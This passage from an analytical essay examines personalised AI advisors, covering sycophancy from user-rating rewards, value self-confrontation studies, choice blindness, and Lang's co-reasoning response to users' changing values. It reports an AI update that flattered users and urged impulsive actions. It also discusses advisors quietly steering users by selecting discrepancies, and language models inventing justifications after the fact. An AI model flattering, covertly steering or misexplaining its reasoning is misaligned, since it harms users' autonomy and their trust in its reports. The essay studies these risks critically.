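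Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers felt that something was off, but the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it within days. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

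### What users and preference models reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. It remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because those users still held the beliefs.

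This fits the account of early approval and later regret, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers identified actual distortion partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give poor ratings. Users also choose which conversations to rate. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left the question for them to answer.

Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test on a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to lead an AI to take over from the user, kept the 360 most likely to succeed, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to choose the best answer from increasingly large batches. The share of disempowering answers among those chosen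 should have risen with batch size if the model favoured them, but it barely rose or fell.

The training signal was therefore less skewed than one would expect from users' own ratings, though it did nothing to correct the problem. The result is also imprecise. The AI grader sometimes gave different grades to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

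Developers could change what they reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief, set just high enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. Applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false, and no one can label Ruth's preference for the job as false. *RLHS* (2025) instead shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In simulations and experiments with people, this left users better off than training on immediate ratings did, and they remained satisfied. It should work well where the outcome is a matter of fact, such as whether Ruth can afford the rent. Whether she will be glad she moved depends partly on what she cares about by then, and any simulation of that would be a guess.

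### When deferring is reasonable

Users may also rate these conversations highly because they want to defer and have good reason to. Sharma and colleagues accept this possibility, and hold that deference is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions against a person's values. Someone who is exhausted, or who knows that she writes cruel messages when angry, may serve her own values best by letting an advisor write the message. A religious user may sincerely want guidance from a tradition rather than to work everything out alone. An advisor that refused all such requests would impose an ideal of independence that these users don't share.

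The argument is sound for users who know what they are deferring to. A patient who trusts a doctor can rely on the doctor's training and professional duties, which don't depend on whether the patient likes the diagnosis. Ruth has less to rely on. She will seldom learn whether the advice was good, and if the advisor is sycophantic, its advice depends on what she seemed to want when she asked. She may believe she has consulted an independent judge when the advisor has only repeated her own leaning. Cheng and colleagues' participants found flattering and critical models equally objective, so they would have had trouble telling the difference.

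Removing the flattery would make deference safer, but Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient". An advisor could often disagree with Ruth for good reasons and still make all her decisions if she kept asking it to.

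## Whether dialogue can show a gap between stated values and conduct

An advisor can influence Ruth by comparing what she says with what she does, even if it recommends nothing and decides nothing for her. Suppose she has told it that her partner comes first, but has also mentioned working six of the last eight Sundays. Pointing out the mismatch might help her more than an opinion about the job would. Lang expects co-reasoning advisors to press users on discrepancies between the values they state, the values they aspire to and the way they behave.

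The comparison helps Ruth only if the gap is real, the advisor detects it, and she benefits from seeing it. Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others. For example, a technique might change people's behaviour even if the gap it showed them was made up.

### How far people act on their stated values

People often fail to do what they say they approve of. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues) describes a 1972 study by Bickman in which 94% of 500 people said they favoured removing litter, but only 2% picked up litter that the researcher had deliberately left outside. Some of the rest may not have seen it, and a single act can't show how well a person's general values match their conduct over months.

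In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of values and decisions. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two AI models write possible responses, each expressing one of ten values from Schwartz's theory. They enrolled 55 people in the United States and analysed the 47 who passed attention checks. These participants filled in a 40-item values questionnaire, then chose one of four responses to each of more than 100 requests. Across the ten values, their questionnaire scores and choices correlated at r = 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

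This is weak evidence about any individual. The correlation appears to compare the group's average questionnaire profile with its average profile of choices, and averages can hide what each person does. Suppose half a group say they value security most but always choose the ambitious option, while the other half say they value achievement most but always choose the safe one. The two average profiles would match, although every member contradicted their own answers. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only ten values. I roughly calculate that the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

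Some of the mismatch probably has causes other than hypocrisy. When participants saw the same scenario twice in a session, they chose the same response only 69% of the time, and this inconsistency limits how closely their choices can match their questionnaire answers. Some responses were also more sensible than others. In one scenario, a parent complains that an ex-partner is taking their three-year-old to meet a new girlfriend, despite having agreed to discuss it first. The options include proposing a meeting and reminding the ex-partner of the family's traditions. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still propose the meeting because it seems more likely to work. The average human choices correlated at 0.99 with those of ten AI models, which suggests that some responses suited the problem better regardless of who was choosing.

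Choosing an option in a scenario isn't conduct either, because the participants didn't have to ring the ex-partner or live with the result. The study shows that two ways of asking people about their values can give different answers, so an advisor has reason not to rely on one questionnaire. It doesn't show how often people act against their values in real life.

### What an advisor can detect

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether an AI could work out people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that posed as a curious friend. They sent it 159 messages on average. Day's instructions didn't mention values. An AI model then used each person's chats to answer the 57-item values questionnaire for them, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

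The two sets of answers agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. On the six-point scale, 64% of the model's answers fell within one point of the participant's, compared with the 44% expected if both answers were chosen at random (16 of the 36 possible pairs). The model did best on humility and achievement, and poorly on the security of society and concern for one's public image. It also tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition, a bias that Yun and colleagues suspect came from its training data.

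After a long interview about the results, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. But only 5 had picked the AI's chart when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on the AI's answers and one on their own questionnaire answers. At least 8 people were therefore convinced even though they had judged that the questionnaire described them better. Their conviction is evidence of the system's persuasiveness, but weak evidence of its accuracy.

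Individual cases show why a difference between the two sources is hard to interpret:

| What the question asked about | Own rating | AI's estimate | The AI's reason or the person's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | The topic had never come up; he decided that the AI was right |
| Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | She said she cares a lot but does little for the cause |
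| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | The AI cited a cheap kebab he had enjoyed; he found this forced |
| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | The AI cited her embarrassment about herself; she said she doesn't care what others think |

The first three people have identical scores, but only the woman who cares about nature clearly recognized a gap between her values and her conduct. The model had mistaken one man's lunch for evidence about his ambitions. It had treated another man's silence about national security, which he had rated highly, as indifference. He responded, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He may instead have learned something true about himself. Both explanations predict his agreement, so it can't show which is correct.

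### Why neither source is the truth about a person

People describe themselves inaccurately for several reasons, so the advisor's estimate can't be checked against Ruth's own account as if that account were the truth. Two of Yun and colleagues' participants found they had misread questions. Another attributed her moderate answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale. The man who accepted the AI's estimate on national security also thought people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better. He noticed that his wish to be rich "kind of leaks through" in his chats, although he had told himself otherwise.

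Chat logs cover only what someone chose to discuss with a chatbot, in whatever mood they were in. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would base its impression of her only on her job. If Ruth consults her advisor mostly about the offer, it will have far more evidence about her ambition than about her loyalty to friends, whom she never needs to discuss. Chat logs also record what people say about their conduct rather than the conduct itself. The advisor knows about the Sundays because Ruth mentioned them, but it doesn't know about the Saturdays she spent with her partner's mother.

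Lang would also give an advisor records such as purchases, searches and wearable data, while keeping the user's testimony as evidence in its own right. This would catch some things that Ruth forgets or prefers not to mention. But records of what she did don't show why she did it. She may have worked on those Sundays because she is ambitious, because she fears losing her job, or because her partner is retraining and they need the money, in which case the work expressed the value it seemed to contradict.

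An advisor can therefore detect a possible discrepancy more reliably than it can interpret it. Ruth has to supply the missing reasons, so it matters how people respond when someone confronts them with an inconsistency.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation

The psychologist Milton Rokeach began studying this at Michigan State University in 1966. Other researchers usually created inconsistency by getting people to act against their attitudes or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. Rokeach wanted to expose inconsistencies that people already had among their values and attitudes but were unaware of. In this theory, the inconsistency that matters is between how people see themselves and how they think they have behaved. It makes them dissatisfied with themselves, and they change to get rid of the feeling.

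McLellan, who examined the parts of the procedure separately in a 1974 thesis, distinguishes three kinds of information that it gives people. Put in order, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Participants rank a list of values, including freedom and equality.
2. The experimenter shows them their own rankings again.
3. The experimenter shows them how their peers ranked the same values.
4. The experimenter interprets the figures, to make participants aware of any conflict between their values and their view of themselves.
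5. Researchers measure the values again later, which in McLellan's experiment was after four weeks.

This procedure had already led participants to rank equality and freedom higher. Rokeach intended such results, and described the research as an investigation of "long-range changes in values, attitudes, and behavior". Self-confrontation was not neutral, because the experimenter decided which values to discuss and supplied an interpretation that made the participant's ranking look bad. If the experimenter had instead told someone who ranked freedom high and equality low that this showed a healthy independence, that person would have had little reason to change.

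Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, showed how much depends on the experimenter's choice. They had 175 students at Cardiff University rank 16 values, then showed most of them fictitious average rankings for Cardiff students. The researchers randomly assigned each of these students to see one of four versions, which gave the top four places to values from different groups on Schwartz's circle. The students compared these rankings with their own, read a flattering explanation of what the top four values showed about their peers, and wrote an explanation themselves. A control group did a memory task instead. Everyone then ranked 16 different values, so nobody could copy the rankings they had seen.

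| Values the invented peers put first | Change in values of that kind | Change in the opposite kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | up 2.3 places | down 2.6 |
| Self-enhancement | up 2.3 | down 2.5 |
| Openness to change | up 2.4 | down 1.8 |
| Conservation | up 2.7 | down 2.2 |

In the control group, no kind of value moved by more than a quarter of a place. The method worked about equally well in all four directions. The researchers' choice of feedback moved some students towards ambition and others towards helping people.

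A ranking forces some values down when others go up, but it doesn't determine which ones fall. Here the opposite values fell, while the two unrelated kinds barely moved. However, Maio and colleagues measured the change within the same session, so it may have faded by the next day. Students may also have been conforming to what they thought was the norm at their university, rather than noticing a conflict in themselves. An advisor can easily combine the two. If it tells Ruth, "Most people in your position put their relationship first," it gives her a norm along with a discrepancy, and she has no way to check whether that is true.

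An advisor can also choose which true discrepancy to raise. Suppose Ruth has told her advisor that she values both her partner and her career. It could point to the six Sundays, which would make her feel that she neglects her partner, or to the promotion deadline she let pass last spring, which would make her feel that she neglects her career. Both observations are accurate, but if the advisor raises only one of them in the week when she has to answer the job offer, it steers her as surely as a recommendation would. She is also less likely to question this influence, because the evidence comes from her own life.

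### Changing conduct or revising the value

Ruth can close the gap by working less on Sundays, or by deciding that her partner matters less to her than she had said. She can also reject the description or live with the inconsistency. People who hope an advisor will help users live up to their values usually have the first outcome in mind, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

The best long-term evidence of a practical benefit comes from an experiment on dieting. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, first found that successful dieters gave wisdom more priority over happiness than unsuccessful dieters did. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment. The self-confrontation group ranked their values and learned how the priorities of successful and unsuccessful dieters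 differed. They lost more weight than the others over two months, and the loss persisted for another year.

This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than a questionnaire answered the same afternoon, although each group had only about 29 people. It also shows that pursuing a goal the user accepts can change the user's values in ways they never requested. Participants seem to have lost weight because they came to value wisdom more relative to happiness. The ranking and the weight changed over the same two months, so losing weight may instead have altered the ranking. But if Schwartz and Inbar-Saban are right about the mechanism, people who wanted to be thinner ended up with different priorities, which could also affect how they spend their money or whether they leave a dull job. An advisor that used this method should tell its users in advance.

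Dickerson and colleagues measured conduct directly. During a drought in California, they approached 80 women on their way from a university swimming pool to the showers, all of whom said they supported saving water. One group answered questions that reminded them of their own waste, such as whether they always turned the water off while soaping. A second group signed a flyer that urged people to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group did both, to make them feel hypocritical, and a fourth did neither. Another researcher, who didn't know each woman's group, showered nearby and timed her shower.

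| Group (20 women each) | Average shower | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 302 seconds | 7 |
| Reminder of their own waste | 248 | 14 |
| Signed flyer | 241 | 14 |
| Both | 221 | 14 |

Women who did both took showers 27% shorter than the control group's, the only statistically significant difference in shower length. The reminder is the part that resembles an advisor pointing out a gap, and its separate effect is uncertain. Adding it to the flyer shortened showers by another 21 seconds, which could easily be chance, and did not change how many women turned the water off. The combination has more support from a related experiment that Dickerson and colleagues describe, in which 83% of students who had both advocated condom use and recalled their own lapses bought condoms at a discount, significantly more than in any other group.

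The swimmers could easily become consistent by taking shorter showers. They had also just told a stranger that they supported saving water, and half of them had signed their names to it, so abandoning the value would have been awkward. Ruth may find it easier to change her value than her behaviour. She could lose the promotion by giving up her Sundays, but she could revise her view of the relationship that evening with no immediate loss and without anyone else knowing. According to cognitive dissonance theory, on which the experiment was based, people want to reduce the discomfort of inconsistency and may do so by changing either their attitudes or their behaviour. It seems plausible that they often change whichever is easier. If Ruth's behaviour is hard to change, an advisor that confronts her with the gap could therefore weaken the value it was trying to help her honour, and it would be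 hard to tell afterwards whether she had changed her mind or found an excuse.

The wording of a question can also make a gap easy to find. All the women who were asked admitted that they did not always take the shortest possible shower, but hardly anyone could have answered otherwise. An advisor that asked whether Ruth always puts her partner first could find a gap in any week. It would be fairer to ask whether she gives the relationship as much time as she thinks it needs.

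Ruth could reduce the risk of steering by choosing the value herself. If she asks for help spending more time with her partner, reminders about Sundays serve a goal she set. If the advisor raises the subject unasked, it could at least mention evidence that points the other way, including the missed promotion.

### Growing into a false description

The advisor's observations about Ruth have been true so far. Lang's interference problem begins when she accepts a false one, and it can develop gradually. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 6, but her advisor estimates 2 because she has never mentioned her family's customs. The advisor tells her that these customs don't seem to mean much to her. She wonders whether she has only been going along with the customs, and skips a family gathering she would normally attend. Some months later, she rates tradition at 3.

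The difference between Ruth's rating and the advisor's estimate has fallen from 3 points to 1 because she has moved towards its mistake. Anyone who checks the advisor against her latest answers will conclude that it has got to know her better. Better agreement over time is therefore poor evidence that a personalised advisor is accurate. Developers would need to compare its estimates with ratings that users gave before seeing the estimates.

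Such errors may also run in the same direction for many users. If advisors share the bias that Yun and colleagues found, they will tend to describe users as more independent and less traditional than they are. Self-direction and tradition lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so even modest acceptance of these descriptions could push a whole population of users away from conservation and towards openness to change, while each user believed that the advisor was reflecting their own personality. A personalised advisor would then have a similar effect to a generic one that promotes independence.

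Lang thinks the danger depends partly on how the advisor conducts the conversation. An advisor that sticks to factual claims and states them with little bias would pose less risk than one that exploits emotions or bypasses deliberation. Self-confrontation is hard to place on this scale because it can rely on accurate facts but, on Rokeach's account, changes people by making them dissatisfied with themselves. A user who feels ashamed may accept an explanation of her behaviour because she expects it to bring relief, without examining whether it is right.

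Lang considers the interference problem easier to manage than the Anchoring Problem, partly because advertisers, friends and family already influence people's values. That is true, but a friend who misjudges Ruth doesn't usually keep a written profile of her and base every later conversation on it. Co-reasoning would let Ruth correct the AI advisor's profile of her by giving reasons, but only if she notices that it is wrong.

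### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can miss large errors about themselves. In the original experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many gave confident and detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

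Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of judgement that developers use to train AI models. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

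The figure of 91% overstates how many people were unaware. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had reported no swaps described what had happened, so they may have noticed something and kept quiet. In some other cases, participants' justifications matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it without realizing that the text had changed. Detection was also difficult because the texts were unfamiliar, the choice had no consequences, and participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained themselves.

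Ruth knows her partner much better than these participants knew a paragraph about Lucifer, so her case is closer to the earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes that Wu summarizes. In those experiments, people detected between a third and a half of the swaps at the time, several times the rate for faces, but some defended the opposite of what they had said about contested issues. The effects can also outlast the conversation. After a swap, people's later choices between faces shifted towards the one they had wrongly been told they preferred, and reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

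These results support two steps of the interference problem, that people sometimes accept a false report of their own view and that accepting it can change what they prefer afterwards. They don't show that a person's values would change, since people can check a claim that they care little about their family against a lifetime of experience. However, a claim about a value is vague enough that this experience may not rule it out. Ruth could remember ticking a particular box, but almost anyone can recall times when they put themselves first, and an advisor that calls Ruth ambitious at heart will prompt her to do so. A direct test would alter some of the rankings in a person's values questionnaire, ask the person to explain the altered rankings, and measure their values and decisions over the following months.

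An advisor could create a similar situation without intending to deceive. When it summarizes old conversations, it may turn a user's remark "I'm afraid my career is taking over" into a note that her career comes first. If it reminds her of this "priority" months later, she may explain why she holds it. Remembering past conversations therefore helps only if the advisor has recorded them correctly.

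Yun and colleagues recommend slowing users down before they accept such descriptions. An advisor could ask for Ruth's own view first, give reasons against its interpretation as well as for it, and link to the messages it relies on. Ruth could then see at once from the original wording that the summary was faulty. Reasons alone are a weaker safeguard, because a fluent explanation can make a mistake more convincing. In Yun and colleagues' study, the AI wrote its explanations in the first person, as though the participant were speaking. The man who had rated national security at 5 read that it was "not really something I think about". He might have been harder to persuade if the AI had written that none of his messages mentioned the subject.

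## How an advisor should respond when a user's values seem to change

Even an accurate profile of a user goes out of date. When a user disowns a value that her advisor has on record, the advisor can keep basing its advice on the old value or switch to the new one. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the Anchoring Problem and proposes co-reasoning to solve it.

### The lapsed vegetarian

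Lang's personalised advisor tries to narrow the gap between its model of the user as she is and its model of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to become. The second model also has to cover how she wants to change. For example, someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through a better diet hasn't asked to lose them in a month by any means necessary.

In Lang's example, a user, here called Anna, is staying with a generous host who offers a meat dish, and she asks her advisor whether to eat it. The advisor models her as a lapsed vegetarian who wants to be a strict one, so it suggests that she decline. Anna replies that she doesn't identify with this picture. She is denying that these are her ideals, not asking to set them aside for one evening.

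If Anna and the advisor have understood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What may have happened | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | Anna never wanted to be a strict vegetarian, and the advisor inferred it from a month of recipe searches | Correct the record, including the past |
| Real change | She did want to be one, but her values have changed | Update the record from now on |
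| Weakness of will or self-ignorance | She still wants to be one but denies it, perhaps because the dish smells good | Keep the record and help her act on it |

The user's wording is a first clue to whether her values have changed. "I no longer care about that" suggests they have, while "I never cared about that" suggests the advisor had misunderstood them. But someone whose will has weakened may say either, and may believe it.

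### Why neither fixed rule works

An advisor could settle every conflict between a user's old and new values by "dropping anchor", Lang's phrase for keeping the values the user started with. This would stop Anna from abandoning vegetarianism over one tempting meal, but it would also hold her to vegetarianism if she had outgrown it. People generally accept that values can genuinely change, which is partly why the law lets them rewrite their wills and divorce.

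Simulations by three Google DeepMind researchers suggest what an outdated record could cost. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users who do best when their values fit their surroundings, which keep changing. The advisor pulls each user towards its record of her values, and the record follows her with a delay. In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, her values trail her surroundings by this many time steps:

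lag = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

α is the strength of the advisor's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast the user adapts on her own. With the study's standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the advisor had no pull on her. She would be 120 steps behind if the advisor updated five times more slowly, and 24 behind if it updated five times faster.

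The simulated users may not notice that they and their advisor are both falling behind. They stop relying on an advisor when its record no longer matches their values, but a strong pull keeps the record and their values close together, so they keep trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

These results seem to favour the opposite rule, "chasing the horizon", in which the advisor adopts whatever values the user now professes. However, the simulation leaves out weakness of will. Apart from small random fluctuations, its users never abandon a value they would still endorse on reflection, whereas Anna might. An advisor that followed her every change would revise its record of her ideals during dinner, and could not remind her of the earlier ones if she regretted the meal the next morning. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid updating could make the system swing back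 and forth.

In the hardest cases, an advisor can't tell from what a user says whether she has changed her mind or is rationalizing. Lang borrows an example from Giubilini and Savulescu, in which a user asks for utilitarian advice, finds it far too demanding, and adopts a milder morality. She may have discovered what she believed all along, or she may be making an excuse to keep her money. Lang is suspicious of any step from "I find this intolerably hard" to "this ideal asks too much", because living up to one's values often feels intolerable at the time. The suspicion is reasonable, but some ideals really are too demanding, and a person trying to live by one is well placed to find that out.

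### What Lang takes from Callard

To tell these cases apart, Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of akrasia, or weakness of will. Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, a person wants two things but circumstances allow only one. A traveller with one day in town may have to choose between a mountain hike and a Beethoven concert, but loving mountains doesn't make her love Beethoven any less. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires themselves directly oppose each other. Anna, a vegetarian, thinks the pleasure of eating meat shouldn't count at all, but as a hungry guest she is tempted by it anyway. Lang compares this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. Weighing the two sides doesn't help, because each leaves out what matters in the other.

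On this account, an akratic person has a dominant outlook, which she endorses when she thinks it over, and a subordinate one, from which she acts. This explains how she can know better and still eat the meat. Lang holds that akrasia occurs only in intrinsic conflicts, so the advisor can first check whether the user's conflict is intrinsic. Lang doesn't mention that the dinner itself might be an extrinsic conflict. If Anna wants to eat the dish to avoid hurting her host, her kindness and her vegetarianism conflict only because of the circumstances that evening, and she isn't being akratic.

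Lang would have the advisor support the dominant outlook by default, because the user endorses it and usually has a history with it. The user must be able to challenge that default, since new values often begin in the subordinate outlook. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong and feels guilty about it. An advisor that supported Huck's considered judgement would have told him to hand Jim over.

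On Callard's account of aspiration, an aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully understand, so she acts on reasons that only the person she hopes to become could properly explain. Someone who takes a course in classical music because she wants to love the music can't yet say what is so good about it. She needs mentors, but in Callard's phrase, no mentor can "implant a love of music". The advisor therefore can't conclude that vegetarianism doesn't matter to Anna just because she struggles to explain why it does.

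In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) draws on Callard to argue that while a person's goal is still forming, others have to judge an AI's help by how it affects her ability to understand and revise the goal, as well as by how well it advances the goal. This is a problem for an advisor designed to narrow the gap between users and their aspirational selves. Lang admits that people's pictures of those selves are often incomplete, romanticized or contradictory, and moving closer to a flawed picture may not be progress.

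### Co-reasoning as a procedure

Lang intends co-reasoning as a middle way between docility and paternalism. The advisor contributes its memory and its ability to compare patterns over time. The user contributes introspection and her experience of a life that the advisor can't see. When the two disagree about her values, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The advisor asks what the user used to believe, what she thought and felt when it gave its advice, and what seems different now.
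2. It expects her to hold the values she held before unless something has changed.
3. Both sides give reasons. The user explains why the advisor should believe that her values have changed, though she doesn't have to defend the new values themselves. The advisor explains why it doubts her.
4. It asks for more explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained than when it is small and has an obvious cause.
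5. It revises its models if her reasons are good enough, and leaves them alone while the evidence is unclear.

The advisor has no veto over Anna's choices. She can eat the dish whatever the advisor concludes, and it can only decline to change its own models.

In an invented example of how this might go, Anna writes, "I'm not a vegetarian any more, so stop treating me like one." The advisor answers that in March she told it she wanted to give up meat for good, and asks whether it misunderstood her or something has changed. Anna says she meant it in March. The advisor explains that it has doubts because she has never mentioned this change before and has a meat dish in front of her. It asks how she felt when it suggested declining the dish. "Tired," Anna writes. "Not guilty. I gave up meat because of factory farms, and these people have six sheep and know them all by name. I've been thinking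 about it since I helped feed them on Monday." The advisor asks whether she would eat factory-farmed meat at home. "No. That hasn't changed." The advisor offers to record that she objects to factory farming but not to all meat, and asks if that is right.

Anna's most important answers are that she feels no guilt and that her doubts began several days before the meal. Lang treats inner conflict, or a sense of having betrayed one's principles, as a sign of akrasia, and a feeling of distance from an old ideal as a sign of real change. The conversation also produces a description that neither side had at the start. In Lang's own example, the lapsed utilitarian similarly turns out to believe that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice.

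The requirement to give reasons is harder for the advisor to meet than for Anna. Lang wants the advisor's explanations to reflect how it reached its conclusion, but concedes that language models often make up their justifications after the fact. Lang hopes that tools for inspecting a model's inner workings will help. Until they do, Anna may be answering an objection from the advisor that had nothing to do with its actual doubts.

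The requirement also works badly for some decisions. In what the philosopher Chang calls a hard choice, neither option is better overall and the person has to commit herself to one. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* gives the example of someone choosing whether to become a physician or a philosopher. She has to find reasons why she personally wants to help others or pursue truth, and may adopt one from an AI's text. The paper considers the objection that this makes the AI the author of her decision. In co-reasoning, the advisor might suggest a reason and later accept it from the user as evidence that her values had changed, and so would only be checking its own suggestion. If she commits herself but can't say why, Lang's rule seems to leave the old record in place.

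Lang still presents leaving the user room to decide as a strength of the design. *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (Queloz, 2025) argues against personalising moral advisors because truths about value don't form a tidy system, so an advisor that extrapolates from a user's past values may miss what she should do next. Lang quotes Queloz's objection that a personalised model tries to predict what the user must decide, and replies that this counts only against advisors that dictate. Lang's reply is right about Anna's meal, but the advisor still predicts her values whenever it gives advice, and it keeps that prediction until she persuades it otherwise.

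### Weighing the user's answer

Lang gives no formula for weighing a user's answer. Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with new evidence, offers one. The numbers in this example are invented and are not Lang's. Before Anna explains herself, the advisor assigns a probability to each explanation. It then estimates how likely she would be to give a calm, well-reasoned answer if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total (0.33) gives the new probabilities:

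| Explanation | Before | Chance of a calm, reasoned answer | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Real change | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Weakness of will or self-ignorance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

After Anna's answer, weakness of will goes from the most likely explanation to the least likely. A real change is now only slightly more likely than not (0.55), but the advisor doesn't need to be sure of it. The record would also be wrong about her if the model were faulty (0.30), so the probability that the record needs revising is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85.

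The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, which reflects an assumption that people who are fooling themselves seldom explain themselves calmly. A designer who thought people are good at making excuses might choose 0.6 instead. The same answer from Anna would then leave weakness of will as the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.52. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people readily justified choices they had never made, give some support to the higher figure.

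Anna chose neither theory. Lang accepts that an advisor can't be neutral about how values change, and explains why users can't choose the theory. Suppose Anna asked her advisor to replace Callard's account with another. The advisor would have to use Callard's account to judge whether her request was valid, and if it agreed, it would reject the account it had relied on to agree. The same problem affects any attempt to personalise an advisor's rules for accepting revisions.

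Lang suggests that developers could disclose the theory, for example by advertising a "Callardian" advisor and explaining in plain terms what that means. Disclosure would help, but Anna most needs to know that sounding upset could count against her, and she wouldn't learn that from the label alone.

### When objecting counts as weakness

Suppose Anna answers angrily. If the chances of a calm answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the chances of any other answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. One angry reply raises the probability of weakness of will from 0.5 to 0.67. If the advisor treats a second angry reply as fresh evidence, the probability reaches 0.81. Each angry objection therefore makes the advisor more confident that Anna doesn't mean what she says. But people also get angry when a machine keeps misdescribing them after they object, so these likelihoods could be badly wrong.

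Lang partly answers this by treating signs of akrasia as only provisional evidence, requiring the advisor to explain its scepticism, and having it hold off when the data are unclear. These rules give Anna something to argue against, but the advisor can still count her arguments as signs of akrasia. It would be safer for the advisor to ignore her tone, count repeated objections once, and ask again a week later, when nobody is offering her meat.

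A delay would also give any brief shift in her priorities, like the one Rahman and colleagues found, time to fade. A week might be too short, though, if conversations about a user's own life have longer-lasting effects.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the advisor keeps using its old record of Anna's values. It may go on recommending vegetarian restaurants and treating each meat dish as a lapse. Lang doesn't say what the advisor should recommend in the meantime. It could mark the value as disputed and tell Anna what it would suggest under each description of her.

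*Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, gives the user more control. Its advisor may remind her that she previously put family time first, but she can edit her goals and their weights, reject a line of reasoning, and override the defaults. With these controls, Anna could end the dispute herself, but she could also delete an ideal in a moment of weakness. An advisor could combine the approaches by accepting her edit at once and asking about it a week later.

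### Repugnant values

An advisor that helps people live by their own values may help some of them do harm. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who thinks coercive sterilization is justified. Lang's replies include accepting the risk, since many technologies have both good and bad uses, and excluding values far outside accepted moral debate, much as commercial chatbots already refuse some requests. Lang admits that such an exclusion wouldn't affect a teenager whose wish to be an influencer makes him vain and materialistic.

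Lang's preferred reply is that co-reasoning subjects people to scrutiny, and that people tend to give up bad values as they come to know themselves. Lang adds, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, that people abandon a value more decisively after trying it and being disappointed than when others refuse to consider it.

This reply fits poorly with the procedure. The advisor presses users about discrepancies, and a eugenicist who says what he believes and acts on it shows none. He would face questions only if he began to waver, say after working with a disabled colleague. If the change were sudden and he couldn't explain it, the advisor would ask for more justification and keep supporting his old outlook by default. The appeal to experience also works better for the teenager, who would bear most of the disappointment himself, than for the eugenicist, whose experiment would harm other people.

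An advisor could ask probing questions even when a user is consistent, as Lang might reply, but it would then need some standard other than the user's own values for deciding which views to probe, which would make it even less neutral.

### Queloz's political objection

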